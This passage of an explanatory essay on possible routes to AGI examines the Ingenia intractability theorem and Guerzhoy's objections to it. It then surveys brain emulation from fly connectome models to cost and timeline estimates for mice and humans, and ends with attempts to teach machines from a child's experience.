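The fraction on the right is the probability of picking a human behaviour by chance, and ε(n) is the margin by which the program must beat chance. The margin only has to be "non-negligible", which means at least 1/n^d for some fixed d once n is large. Ingenia also only has to succeed with non-negligible probability, not every time.

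This is a very low bar. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 1,000 possible behaviours, of which ten are human in any given situation, so a random choice would be human 1% of the time. With n = 100 and d = 2, the program has to beat chance by only one in 10,000, so one that behaved like a person 1.01% of the time would pass. Van Rooij and colleagues chose easy conditions deliberately, reasoning that if this task is infeasible, the real one must be harder still. They also allow that the program may run quickly once found, so the difficulty lies entirely in finding it.

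### The Ingenia theorem

The proof is a reduction. It shows that anyone with a tractable method for Ingenia's problem could also solve a problem that is already known to be intractable. In that other problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance, the solver receives strings of n digits, each with a label of 0 or 1, and a promise that one of two things is true:

- Some efficient program of length k or less predicts every label correctly.
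- No program of length k or less predicts labels with a probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(n^a), where a is a constant between 0 and 1.

The solver has to say which of the two statements is true. For n = 10,000 and a = 1/2, the second allows an advantage of only 1/2^100 over coin-tossing. Van Rooij and colleagues rely on Hirahara's (2022) proof, in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, that telling the two cases apart is hard even though they are so different.

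Now suppose that someone had a tractable learning method M for Ingenia's problem. They could solve Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

1. Treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, and set K equal to k.
2. Run M many times, and test each program it produces on fresh examples.
3. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

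If a perfect program exists, M will eventually produce a program with an advantage of at least 1/n^d. If none exists, no program of the permitted length has such an advantage. Detecting an advantage of ε takes roughly 1/ε² test examples, so detecting this one takes roughly n^(2d), a fixed power of n. The procedure would therefore be tractable, which contradicts Hirahara's result, so M cannot exist. Van Rooij and colleagues call this the Ingenia theorem.

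The last step needs the length limit, because a much longer program might do better than chance even when no short one can. Hirahara places the setting between "proper" learning, where the answer must have the same restricted form as the rule behind the data, and "improper" learning, where any efficient program will do. Developers of large networks are closer to improper learning, since they don't need a program near the minimum length. It may be possible to extend the argument to longer programs, because some functions from cryptography seem to be unlearnable whatever the program's length.

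If the theorem applied to human behaviour, any AI system built in the next few decades would, according to Van Rooij and colleagues, be a "decoy", which looks human in casual use but goes wrong in exponentially many situations. They extend this conclusion to single broad abilities such as language or reasoning. Engineers also could not build the abilities separately and join them together, because that would be a tractable way of building the whole, which the theorem rules out.

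Even then, some routes to AGI would remain open. Ingenia receives only examples of behaviour, but a brain scan would provide a different kind of information. The formal task is also to do what people would do, which differs from doing something well. A chess program can beat every human champion with moves that no human would choose. As Simon argued, an AGI need not behave like a typical human either.

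### Any behaviour or human behaviour

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy argues that the theorem does not apply to human behaviour. He points out that D is the distribution of human behaviour in the description of Ingenia's task, but in the proof it can be any distribution from which a computer can draw examples in polynomial time, and M has to work on all of them. A method that learned human behaviour but failed on other distributions could not be used to solve Perfect-vs-Chance, so its existence would not lead to a contradiction. The proof establishes that some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to learn from examples, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

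To show that the proof is flawed, Guerzhoy replaces "AGI" with "recognising the pictures in ImageNet", a well-known image collection. Every step of the proof is still valid, yet neural networks learned to classify those pictures in 2012. Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that they allow for success on small problems. Guerzhoy's other example is harder to answer. Deciding whether an image's average brightness is above or below 128, on a scale from 0 to 255, is easy to learn for images of any size, but the same argument would imply that it is intractable.

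Human behaviour is far from arbitrary. Chess players' moves obey the rules of chess, and people seldom produce random strings of letters. To prove that learning such behaviour is NP-hard, someone would have to define "human-like" mathematically and then show that hard problems can be translated into human behaviour, and nobody has done either.

Guerzhoy considers repairing the proof by arguing that, because people can follow algorithms, human behaviour may include the outputs of functions that no learner could work out. He doubts that people can carry out arbitrary algorithms in their heads, because their working memory is small. If they use pen and paper, the data might include their intermediate steps, which would make learning easier. Leaving those steps out can make the task impossible but also pointless. For example, neither a learner nor a human onlooker could predict the messages of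 someone who encrypts them with a secret random key.

### Hard problems with easy cases

Guerzhoy compares the theorem to calling a particular logic puzzle intractable because puzzles of that general type are NP-hard. His example is satisfiability, or SAT, which asks whether a set of yes-or-no choices can meet a list of conditions. With 50 choices there are 2^50, or about 10^15, combinations, and no known method keeps the work manageable for every such puzzle. But if each condition involves only two choices, the puzzle can be solved quickly.

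Suppose that a host is deciding which of four people to invite, under these conditions:

- Ana or Ben must come.
- Ana and Cem cannot both come.
- If Ben comes, Cem must come.
- Cem or Dora must come.
- Ana and Dora cannot both come.

If the host invites Ana, Cem must stay away, so Dora has to come. But Ana and Dora cannot both come, so Ana is out. Ben and Cem must then come, which satisfies every condition whether or not Dora comes. Each guess sets off a chain of forced consequences. If the chain leads to a contradiction, the host makes the opposite choice. If it ends without one, the host can keep all those choices and never revisit them. With 50 guests, this means following at most 100 chains instead of checking 10^15 guest lists.

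The method fails with a condition such as "Ana, Ben or Cem must come", because ruling out Ana still leaves a choice between Ben and Cem. The host may then have to guess again, and the guesses multiply. The general problem is NP-hard, but a host whose conditions each involve only two people never has this difficulty.

Human behaviour might be learnable from data, or it might be one of the hard cases. Guerzhoy says he has not shown that it is learnable, only that van Rooij and colleagues have not shown the opposite. For the same reason, he rejects their claim to have found a minimum difficulty for the real task. Their version of the problem is easier in that it supplies perfect data, but it may be harder overall because it requires success on every distribution.

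A program that makes errors in "exponentially many situations" can also have a low error rate. There are about 1.3 × 10^30 strings of 100 binary digits. If all were equally likely, a program that was right 99.9% of the time would still be wrong on about 10^27 of them. Similarly, earlier work had proved that every language model must hallucinate, or produce false statements, on infinitely many inputs. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that such errors can still be very rare.

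Practical experience also suggests that worst-case results are a poor guide to ordinary problems. The Computational Complexity blog post *Respect the P v NP Problem* (June 2026) observes that AI and other advances now deliver most of the benefits people once expected from a proof that P = NP, the claim that every problem in NP can be solved efficiently. Cryptographic codes have remained unbroken, but their designers make them hard to break even in typical cases, whereas nobody designed human behaviour to be hard to predict.

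### What a learner already assumes

Any learner that generalises beyond its examples has to favour some patterns over others. Researchers call these preferences inductive biases. No set of biases performs better than another when averaged over every possible problem, but the right ones can help enormously on a particular problem.

The brightness task shows how much. A learner with no idea of what matters might treat each image as a separate case. Even if the images had only 100 black or white dots, there would be 2^100 of them, and a million examples would reveal nothing about the rest. A learner that assumes that only average brightness matters, and that the cut-off is a whole number, has just 257 rules to choose from. By a standard formula, the number of examples it needs for at most 1% error, with 99% confidence, is

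(ln 257 + ln 100) / 0.01 ≈ 1,015.

This number stays the same however many dots the images contain. Real networks have less extreme biases. For example, a convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole image, which suits pictures because an edge looks much the same wherever it appears.

Guerzhoy presents the neglect of biases as an obstacle to repairing the proof, not as an error in it, since the proof covers every learner, whatever its biases. Anyone who wants to show that learning human behaviour in particular is intractable would have to show that no biases make it feasible. Engineers may never find suitable biases, but their failure would not prove that none exist.

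### How the authors defend the claim

Van Rooij stresses that the distribution D is not completely arbitrary, because a computer must be able to draw examples from it in polynomial time. Guerzhoy points out in reply that this condition is far too weak. It allows distributions of gibberish, as well as cryptographic functions that nobody has shown to occur naturally in human behaviour.

In 2026, van Rooij and Guest repeated the claim in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*. Their article, *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, treats the theorem as established and concludes that the sun will die out before machine learning produces AGI. The main text does not address Guerzhoy's objections, which appeared the same year in the journal that had published the theorem. But its wording is more cautious than the preprint's. Van Rooij and Guest wrote in the preprint that AI systems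 "cannot possibly" approximate human thought and behaviour in any reliable way, and in the published version that they "cannot realistically" do so in any reliable, domain-general way.

As further evidence, Van Rooij and colleagues say that AI systems seem human in loose tests but turn out not to be in rigorous ones, as the theorem would lead one to expect. Rigorous tests can reveal real differences between machines and people, but they cannot show that intractability is the cause, because poor data or a badly designed network would produce the same failures. The theorem also describes what happens as n grows without limit, and does not specify how complex a situation must be before learning becomes infeasible.

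Some companies have called AGI inevitable. Van Rooij and colleagues' best point is the narrower objection that nobody has a method guaranteed to find it. Guerzhoy agrees that AGI has not been proven inevitable. But engineers often succeed without a guarantee, so the lack of one is not a reason to expect failure.

### What children show

Children acquire human behaviour within two decades, from limited experience, which suggests that any analysis implying the task is infeasible contains a mistake. Van Rooij and colleagues reason similarly in their own field. When a formal theory implies that a human ability is intractable, they recommend looking for a revised theory that makes it tractable, because people evidently have the ability.

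They could reply that evolution has already solved the hard part of the problem for a child, while an engineer who has only examples must solve all of it.

This explains why children learn so well, but it does not defend the theorem, which already covers learners with a head start because Ingenia may use any method. The theorem rules out a learner that succeeds on every distribution, and a child could not do that either. No infant could learn to predict a cryptographic function from examples, however well evolution had prepared it. Children are consistent with the theorem because they never have to succeed on every distribution, and a machine may not have to either.

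The practical claim about AI is therefore much narrower than the paper presenting the theorem suggests. A Neerlandistiek report (2024) of a talk by van Rooij states that learning a model of human cognition is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". A head start is one such assumption, but it remains unknown whether engineers can find one that is good enough.

Finding a head start as good as a child's could be very hard. A genome as long as a human's has 2^(6 × 10^9) possible sequences, far too many to try one by one. Evolution avoided such a search by making small changes to organisms that already worked. Guerzhoy (2026) builds on this in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, arguing that if humans arose through physical processes, and producing creatures with human language is intractable unless P = NP, then either P = NP or something exponentially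 unlikely happened on Earth. He finds it easier to doubt the usual assumption that P ≠ NP than to believe in such a coincidence.

Evolution's success is good evidence that mathematics does not forbid producing a human mind, but it is weak evidence about the resources another search would need. Intractability describes how the required resources grow as problems get larger, whereas evolution produced human beings once, at one size, with a whole planet and billions of years to work with. The resources it used may have been finite and still far beyond those of any engineering project. An engineer might avoid such a search by copying the structure from a brain that already has it.

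## Copying a grown brain

Copying a grown brain would spare engineers from repeating evolution or childhood, but nobody has yet copied a mammal's brain. The most successful attempts so far copy the fruit fly's brain and reproduce some of its behaviour with surprisingly crude components. Whether the method could extend to people depends heavily on how much of a brain's ability comes from inherited wiring and how much from later experience.

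### From living tissue to a wiring diagram

Researchers first record how neurons behave in a living animal. The most common method uses neurons genetically altered to glow when active, so a microscope can film thousands at once. Electrodes detect individual spikes, the brief electrical pulses most neurons use to signal, but they record from far fewer cells. Modellers use both kinds of recording to set the properties of simulated neurons and to check the finished model.

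The next step, mapping the wiring, destroys the brain. Technicians preserve the tissue chemically, stain it with heavy metals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre) and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software aligns the pictures and traces every neuron from slice to slice. It sometimes splits one neuron in two or merges two into one, so people must check and correct the tracing, which is called proofreading.

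Proofreading takes so much labour because neurons are long and the slices are thin. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that an axon one millimetre long crosses 50,000 slices of 20 nanometres. If the software makes a mistake at only one slice in 100,000, the chance that it traces the whole axon correctly is

(1 − 0.00001)^50,000 ≈ 0.61.

The chance falls to 0.7% for an axon one centimetre long. Proofreaders spent 33 person-years on the map of one female fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses.

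Even a perfect wiring diagram leaves out much of what a model needs. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) writes in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that such a diagram gives the number of synapses between two neurons, but not how much current each synapse passes, how long the signal takes or how easily the receiving cell fires. Modellers take some of these values from published measurements, guess others and adjust the rest until the model behaves properly.

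Expansion microscopy, a newer technique, could supply some of the missing information. Researchers soak the tissue in a gel that swells, enlarging the tissue until its synapses are visible under an ordinary light microscope. They can also attach fluorescent labels to particular proteins to identify different types of synapse. In 2025 one team imaged about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain this way in six and a half hours. At that time, no complete connectome included these protein labels.

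### A simple model of a neuron

To run a wiring diagram on a computer, modellers need a rule for when each neuron fires. Most models of whole fly brains use the "leaky integrate-and-fire" neuron, which has a single changing voltage, V:

τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + R I(t).

Here I(t) is the current arriving from other neurons, and R is the cell's electrical resistance. Incoming current pushes the voltage up or down, while the leak pulls it back towards its resting value, V_rest. The time constant τ determines how quickly the voltage changes. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires, its voltage resets, and after a short delay the neurons it connects to receive a pulse.

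Suppose, with invented numbers, that τ is 20 milliseconds and the threshold is 7 millivolts above rest. A steady input that could raise the voltage by only 6 millivolts never makes the neuron fire. An input that could raise it by 10 millivolts brings it to the threshold after

20 × ln(10 / (10 − 7)) ≈ 24 milliseconds,

so the neuron fires about 42 times a second. Twice that input makes it fire about 116 times a second. The neuron therefore ignores weak inputs and responds increasingly fast to strong ones.

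The equation treats a neuron as a single point. A real neuron has branches that may process signals separately, and dozens of types of channel that let charged particles through its membrane. More detailed models divide the cell into compartments, each with its own equations, but they need many more measurements.

### A fly brain with one fitted number

In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of more than 127,000 neurons from the female fly's brain, and made almost no attempt to distinguish one neuron from another. Every neuron had the same resting voltage, threshold and time constant. The strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i was

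w_ij = W × s_j × n_ij,

where n_ij is the number of synapses between them, and s_j is +1 if neuron j excites others and −1 if it inhibits them. Machine-learning software had predicted which chemical each neuron releases, and the team used this to choose the sign. W, the strength of a single synapse, was the same throughout the brain and was the only number they fitted.

The team set W using one well-studied response. When a fly tastes sugar, a motor neuron makes it extend its proboscis, the tube it feeds with. They chose W so that when the sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second, this motor neuron fired at about 80% of its maximum rate. They then kept W fixed and used the model to predict other responses.

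To test these predictions, the researchers compared the simulated activity with recordings from real flies. They also switched off particular neurons in flies to see whether a behaviour depended on them, and switched on others to see whether they triggered it. Zanichelli and colleagues report that 91% of 164 predictions were correct. Shiu co-wrote that report, but the comparison was with living animals, and the model also led to the discovery that a little-understood group of taste neurons suppresses feeding.

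This is the best evidence so far on how much detail a brain model can leave out. To predict which neurons take part in feeding, the model apparently needs little more than the wiring and whether each connection excites or inhibits. But the tests covered only feeding and antennal grooming, two well-studied circuits in which a particular sensation triggers a particular movement. The simulated brain is also silent until stimulated, unlike a living brain, which is always active. The simulation leaves out direct electrical junctions between cells, models chemicals such as dopamine crudely, and keeps its connections fixed.

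A model of the fly's visual system supports the same conclusion by a different method. Its designers kept the real wiring of about 45,000 neurons but used training to adjust each cell type's properties until the network could detect motion in film clips. Many of the simulated neurons then responded as their real counterparts do, although nobody had trained them to match recordings. The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* describes a continuing debate over whether wiring reveals function, but in the fly, at least, it seems to reveal a good deal.

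### Giving the fly a body

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a startup where Shiu is a senior scientist, announced that it had connected his brain model to a simulated body. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* quotes the company's claim that this was the first embodied whole-brain emulation to produce multiple behaviours. The model does not meet Schons's standard for a faithful emulation, which includes changeable connections and interacting chemical systems. It is still an advance on a brain with no body, because the simulated fly's movements can alter what it senses next.

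DigitalToo's *La mosca virtual con cerebro real* (2026) describes how the link works. When the simulated fly touches food or gets dust on its antennae, the program injects current into the matching sensory neurons. Activity spreads through the brain model, and the program reads the result from a few neurons that normally carry commands to the body. Two types control turning, another sets forward speed, and the motor neuron from the feeding experiments extends the proboscis. The program repeats this cycle every 15 milliseconds.

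Only a few commands therefore pass from the brain to the body. The brain map did not include the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, which helps coordinate the legs. The brain model could produce a command to turn or speed up, but other software had to convert that command into steps. Realistic walking is weak evidence that the brain model is accurate. A simulated fly's body has even walked realistically with a worm's connectome as its brain, after training by reinforcement learning. Outsiders could also check little of Eon's work at first. When The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* appeared, the company had released code for the brain model, which was already public research, but not for the link to the body.

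A newer map, released by the Janelia research campus in Virginia and Google Research, covers a male fly's entire central nervous system, including the nerve cord, with about 166,700 neurons. By September 2026, enthusiasts were connecting it to video games. Gizmodo's *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly's Brain* (2026) describes one project in which images from the shooting game *Doom* stimulated sensory neurons and a program translated the resulting activity into game controls. In another, the fly's brain steered the hero of *Super Mario 64*, but the character jumped around and repeatedly bumped into walls.

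Mineault looked for the source code of such projects and found that most did not demonstrate a full loop from sensation to movement. One developer, whose version played the rhythm game *Beat Saber*, said that it had learned a single track and could not play others, and it made little use of its visual input. Other developers trained a flexible program to interpret the brain's activity, or let a training algorithm change the connections. Such a program can learn to play while relying little on the fly's wiring, so we learn little about flies from its success. Mineault considers building a working loop through an unaltered connectome an unsolved research problem.

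One hobby project does send information from a body back to the simulated brain. *Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026) describes a simulation of all 166,700 neurons with Shiu's settings. The simulation receives images from a webcam and drives the legs of a small walking machine, whose motion sensors stimulate the neurons that a fly uses for balance and leg position. It runs about one and a half times faster than real time on a single consumer graphics card. But the program reduces the activity of the leg neurons to two motor speeds, one for each side, so the machine could not walk like a fly even if the brain model were perfect.

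### Worms, rats and typical wiring

The worm *C. elegans* still has no convincing digital copy, although researchers published its wiring in 1986. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, simulated the worm's muscles and nerve cells and produced basic crawling. The project lacked measurements of how most of the cells respond to current, and in its early versions the body sent no sensory signals back to the brain. BAAIWorm, a Chinese model from 2024, adds this feedback and simulates 136 of the worm's roughly 300 neurons in detail. After its designers adjusted the connections to match recordings of real worms, the simulated worm zigzagged towards a chemical.

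The fly has been easier to model than the worm, even though it has hundreds of times as many neurons. Most of the worm's neurons probably do not fire spikes, so an integrate-and-fire model suits them poorly. The worm also relies heavily on chemicals that travel outside the synapses. When experimenters stimulated neurons one at a time and measured the effects across more than 23,000 pairs, signals often took routes that no one would predict from the wiring diagram. The number of neurons is therefore a poor guide to how hard a nervous system is to copy. Like the fly's neurons, human neurons fire spikes, but human brains also use many slow chemical signals, and researchers do not know how many of these a model must include.

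The best-known attempt to copy a mammal's brain was the Blue Brain Project, which began in 2005 and aimed to simulate a rodent's brain. The European Union's Human Brain Project took up related goals, with about €1 billion over the decade from 2013. Schons credits Blue Brain with useful tools and data but notes that several of its original goals proved harder than expected.

Blue Brain eventually modelled 4.2 million neurons of rat cortex, with 14.2 billion synapses, but it had no wiring diagram of the tissue. Its software placed model neurons at realistic densities, connected them where their branches came close, and removed connections until the number of synapses matched measurements. The model responded to simulated whisker movements much as living cortex does. Critics replied that many different settings can produce the same overall activity, so the match did not show that the model worked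 the way cortex does.

This method has a more basic problem as a way to copy a mind. Blue Brain's wiring was typical of rats in general and did not come from any particular rat, so it could not contain anything a rat had learned.

### What a scan would have to capture

Mineault notes that connectomes look similar from one fly to the next, and that the wiring itself explains much of how the fly's brain works. For example, the fly's internal compass is a physical ring of neurons, and the connections between them move activity around the ring as the fly turns. A fly does not have to learn to build this circuit, so a scan of one fly captures the wiring behind an ability that nearly all flies share.

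Learning determines much more of what circuits do in the mammalian cortex than in the fly brain, although the cortex also has an innate layout and flies can learn too. A male fly remembers rejection by a female, and even genetically identical flies have lasting individual habits, such as a preference for turning left. The tests of Shiu's model concerned responses that flies share, so their success does not show that a scan can preserve what one animal learned.

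Connection strengths are likely to matter most. Shiu's model treats every synapse as equally strong, so the strength of a connection depends only on how many synapses it has. This cannot capture learning that strengthens a synapse without adding another, which is one of the main ways mammals learn. A scan might still reveal differences in synapse strength. Schons describes a 2021 study in which researchers measured signals between neurons in slices of mouse cortex, examined the same tissue under an electron microscope, and found that larger synapses were stronger. Labeling the receptors at each synapse could improve estimates of its strength. Experience also changes how easily some neurons fire, which may be harder to infer from their shape.

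Fruit flies could provide a direct test of whether brain scans preserve memories. Researchers could train one fly to approach a smell and another to avoid it, scan both brains, and build a model from each scan. If the models responded to the smell in opposite ways, the scans would have preserved a memory and not just the wiring common to the species. Otherwise, the researchers could add details to the models until the difference appeared, and so find out which details store the memory.

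A useful copy must also keep learning, as well as preserve what the brain has already learned. Most current models have fixed connections or include only changes that fade within seconds. At best, a perfect scan run with fixed connections would resemble a person with severe amnesia, who can use what they once knew but won't remember today's conversation tomorrow. It would fail any definition of AGI that includes storing new long-term memories, such as the one by Hendrycks and colleagues.

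A scan alone cannot supply the missing learning rules, because it shows a brain at a single moment. Researchers would have to watch synapses grow, shrink and disappear in living tissue, and work out what causes each change. Zanichelli and colleagues say the field still largely cannot track such changes reliably. Schons's budget of about $100 million for a faithful model of an insect's brain gives no figure for the growth and pruning of connections, only a question mark and the words "no guess". Researchers would have to measure the connections in every brain they copied, but they might need to discover the learning rules only once, because the rules are probably much the same in all healthy people.

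### From a fly to a mouse and a person

Zanichelli and colleagues and Schons give the state of research in late 2025:

| Animal | Neurons | Most neurons recorded individually at one time | Wiring mapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | about 50% | About ten complete maps |
| Larval zebrafish | about 100,000 | about 80% | Whole brain imaged, proofreading under way |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 in the brain | about 1% | One female brain and one male nervous system |
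| Mouse | about 70 million | 1–2% | One cubic millimetre, or 0.2% of the brain, only partly proofread |
| Human | about 86 billion | close to 0% | One cubic millimetre, less than 0.0001% of the brain, with 104 cells proofread |

The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen a long way. Schons puts it at about $16,500 (adjusted for inflation) for the worm in the 1980s, $214 for the fly and $100 for the larval zebrafish. Mouse neurons often cost about $1,000 each because they are larger and more complicated. Even at $100 per neuron, mapping a whole mouse brain would cost $7 billion, the low end of the $7–21 billion that Schons cites, and mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. The price would have to fall to about ten cents per neuron for a human map to cost about as much as the largest scientific projects of the past.

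Most of the expense is proofreading. *Scaling up connectomics*, a report by the British research charity Wellcome, estimates that proofreading a mouse's brain by hand might take about 100,000 person-years, some 3,000 times as long as the fly's. Better software is reducing this quickly. Schons calculates from results published by Google that proofreading could become 84 times as fast, which would leave about 1,200 person-years. He thinks the first mouse map could cost $200–300 million, and each later one $50–75 million, if software did nearly all the work.

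Another approach could make errors easier to correct. Researchers can genetically engineer neurons to produce random combinations of proteins, giving each cell a kind of barcode. If the software loses track of an axon, it can look for the same barcode on the other side of the gap. With 25 proteins, each present or absent, there are about 34 million (2^25) possible codes. A human brain has far more neurons than that, but the software could usually distinguish cells with the same code by their positions. The method requires delivering new genes to almost every neuron before death, which is a much greater obstacle in people than in mice.

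The size of a human brain is also a problem. At current speeds, imaging one within a decade would take about 30,000 electron microscopes working in parallel. The images would fill two to three zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes), a noticeable share of the world's data storage. Storage would mainly be a problem during the mapping, because the finished wiring diagram would take up only one to ten petabytes by Schons's estimate, less than a hundred-thousandth of the space needed for the images.

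Recording brain activity also runs into physical limits. Light scatters in brain tissue, so microscopes can follow individual neurons only to a depth of about 1 to 1.5 millimetres in a mouse. The best recordings of a million neurons capture two images a second, too few to catch single spikes. In people, researchers depend on implanted electrodes that record from at most about a thousand neurons. If current trends continue, Schons expects recording a whole mouse brain to be decades away and thinks recording a whole human brain may never be possible.

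An emulation of a person would therefore probably have to infer how neurons behave from how they look. Schons proposes training software on small pieces of brain for which researchers have both recordings and detailed scans, much as speech-recognition software learns from sound paired with text. The finding that synapse size predicts strength is encouraging, but Schons calls the overall approach speculative and unproven. The approach is weak because a neuron may respond to signals from well outside the recorded piece, so the software would have to learn from incomplete examples.

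Computing power is a smaller obstacle, though still a large one. Researchers at Fudan University in China have simulated 86 billion integrate-and-fire neurons, as many as a human brain contains, on 14,012 graphics processors. The simulation ran between 65 and 119 times slower than real time, so one simulated day would take two to four months. A brain simulated at that speed could not hold a conversation or take part in ordinary life. Moving data between processors slowed the simulation more than the calculations did, and more detailed neurons would need even more computing power.

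The Fudan model was built to test hardware, not to copy a person, though its designers used brain scans of their leader, the mathematician Jianfeng Feng. The scans divided his brain into cubes three millimetres across, each containing many neurons, and measured roughly how strongly the cubes were connected. The software filled in connections between individual neurons at random within those limits. The model's simulated blood-flow signals had a correlation of 0.75 with Feng's real ones across the cortex, but like Blue Brain's rat model, it could not contain what its subject had learned.

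### Whether emulation could come first

Eon said in March 2026 that it planned to emulate a mouse's brain within two years. Wellcome's 2023 report gave 10 to 15 years as a reasonable target for the wiring map alone. Eon could move faster by filling in unmapped wiring with statistical estimates, but the result would share Blue Brain's limitation and could not preserve what a particular mouse had learned.

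Schons thinks that with at least $100 million, researchers could build a well-tested model of an insect-sized brain in three to eight years. If funding is generous and nothing major goes wrong, he expects a mouse emulation in the mid-2030s and a human one in the late 2040s. His more cautious estimate is the mid-2040s to mid-2050s for the mouse and the late 2060s to late 2090s for the human. These dates are one informed enthusiast's judgement. He also assumes that researchers will be able to infer a neuron's behaviour from its appearance, which is unproven, and that they will find the rules by which connections change.

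Emulation seems unlikely to produce the first AGI, because even on Schons's optimistic timetable, every other approach would have to fail to get there until at least the late 2040s. Schons writes that large language models already surpass people in many cognitive tasks, and far more people and money go into developing them than into emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

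Progress in AI could make emulation possible sooner, because AI already traces most of the neurons and could take over proofreading. More capable systems might also design experiments or work out the rules of plasticity. But if emulation needs that much help from AI, it is more likely to come after AGI than lead to it.

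## Giving a machine the experience that forms a mind

Engineers who cannot copy an adult brain might instead try to raise a machine like a child. Researchers have tried parts of this with robots, recordings made by children and simulated worlds, but nobody has yet raised a machine from infancy to adult ability.

### Turing's child machine

Alan Turing came to the idea by working out how long it would take to program an adult mind by hand. Turing (1950) guessed that a machine would need no more than about 10^9 binary digits of storage to pass for a person in a typed conversation. He could write about 1,000 digits of program a day, so sixty people working for fifty years might just manage it:

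60 × 1,000 × 365 × 50 ≈ 1.1 × 10^9.

Turing wanted a faster method, so he proposed programming a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". The evidence on innate wiring suggests that the brain doesn't start out blank, but its initial mechanism could still be compact.

Turing's machine would learn partly from rewards and punishments, repeating whatever had come before a reward. He saw that these could be only part of its education, because they limit how much information the teacher can convey. A reward or punishment, like a yes or no answer, carries at most one bit, while a letter of the alphabet takes log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits. A pupil who knew no English would need about 4,700 such answers to discover a poem of 1,000 letters. The teacher therefore needs another way to communicate, such as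 a language for giving instructions. Developers of language models similarly train them on text first and with rewards later.

Turing did not think the machine needed legs or even eyes, and cited Helen Keller as evidence that two-way communication was enough. But he also saw merit in giving a machine the best available sense organs and teaching it English by pointing at things and naming them. He did not know which approach was right and thought people should try both.

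### A robot raised among people

From 1993, Rodney Brooks's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tried the approach with Cog, a robot that resembled a person from the waist up. Cog had 21 movable joints and could see, hear, and sense its own balance and posture. In *Alternative Essences of Intelligence*, Brooks, Breazeal and colleagues (1998) argued that human intelligence results from gradual development, social contact, a body and the combination of several senses. They also thought that copying these features would make the engineering easier, because a real robot gets gravity, friction and human company "for free", whereas a programmer has to simulate them for a virtual one.

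One experiment shows what they meant by development. Cog first learned which eye movements would bring an object to the centre of its view. It then used this skill to learn to point its arm at the object, which was easier than learning to point from scratch. The group's robots could also find a face, locate the eyes in it, and copy a person who nodded or shook their head.

Infants do most of these things in their first year, and the published results went little further. *MIT Cog* (Scassellati, 2017), a retrospective by a member of the group, suggests that the project's greatest effect was to encourage research on robots that interact with people. However, Cog is weak evidence against raising a machine, because the computers and learning methods of the 1990s could not have learned much from a childhood's worth of experience, even if Cog had been given it.

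### What one child saw and heard

Researchers have since found that recording a child's experience is an easier way to give some of it to a machine. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) used video from a head-mounted camera that one child wore at times between the ages of six and 25 months. The 61 hours of video covered about 1% of the child's waking life in that period and came with 37,500 transcribed utterances.

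Their network converted each video frame into a list of numbers and each utterance into another. Training made the two lists more alike if the frame and the utterance occurred together, and less alike if they did not. If people often say "ball" when a ball is in view, the network gradually associates the word with the sight, even though many other things are visible each time. Psychologists call this cross-situational learning.

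The researchers then gave the network a word and four pictures to choose from. On scenes from the child's own recordings, it chose correctly 61.6% of the time, against 25% for guessing. CLIP, a similar network trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, scored 66.7%. When the researchers shuffled the utterances so that they no longer matched the frames, the network's score fell to 26.7%, so it had learned from words and sights occurring together. But most of what it had learned applied only to the child's own surroundings. On photographs of objects against a white background, it scored 34.7%, while CLIP scored 99.4%.

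More video helps, but the best result also depended on images from outside the children's experience. *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences* (Frank, Tan and colleagues, 2026) used 2,441 hours of video from 48 children and tested 60 common objects in the same way. The best model scored 81.6%, but its visual part had already learned from about 1.7 billion internet images. Models that learned to see only from the children's videos did much worse, though still better than chance.

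Most of the speech was also little help in learning the names of objects. By an automatic rating, only about 10% of the video frames came with an utterance about something visible. When Frank's group trained the best model on those examples alone, its score rose to 88.8%. Toddlers notice what a speaker is paying attention to, which may help them pick out such moments, but the model had no way to do so.

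Children also progress differently from the model. By their first birthday, they have been awake for about 4,000 hours, more than all the video in the study, yet they recognise few of the test words. Their vocabulary then grows much faster than the model's score does with added data. Frank and colleagues suggest that memory, attention and social understanding mature in the second year, but they do not know which matters most.

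The trouble with vision may lie in the learning method rather than in what children see. In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) trained a network on 868 hours from an earlier release of the same video collection. The network was given one frame and a tenth of another from a fraction of a second later, and had to predict the rest of the second frame. To do this well, it had to infer what was moving and how.

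The researchers could then probe the network by altering its input. If they shifted a small patch of a cup, for example, the network predicted that the rest of the cup would move and the table would stay still, which showed where the cup ended. Without any labelled examples, the network identified the farther of two points more than 90% of the time. It did almost as well on most tasks after training on just 132 hours from one child. The tests covered motion, depth, objects and simple physics over a moment or two, but not learning words or remembering a hidden object, which infants learn to do.

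### Learning a language from as many words as a child hears

Researchers have also studied how much grammar a network can learn from a child-sized amount of text. In BabyLM, an annual competition that began in 2023, entrants train language models on at most 10 million or 100 million words. One common test uses pairs of sentences that differ in a single point of grammar, such as "The keys to the house are lost" and "The keys to the house is lost". A model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability.

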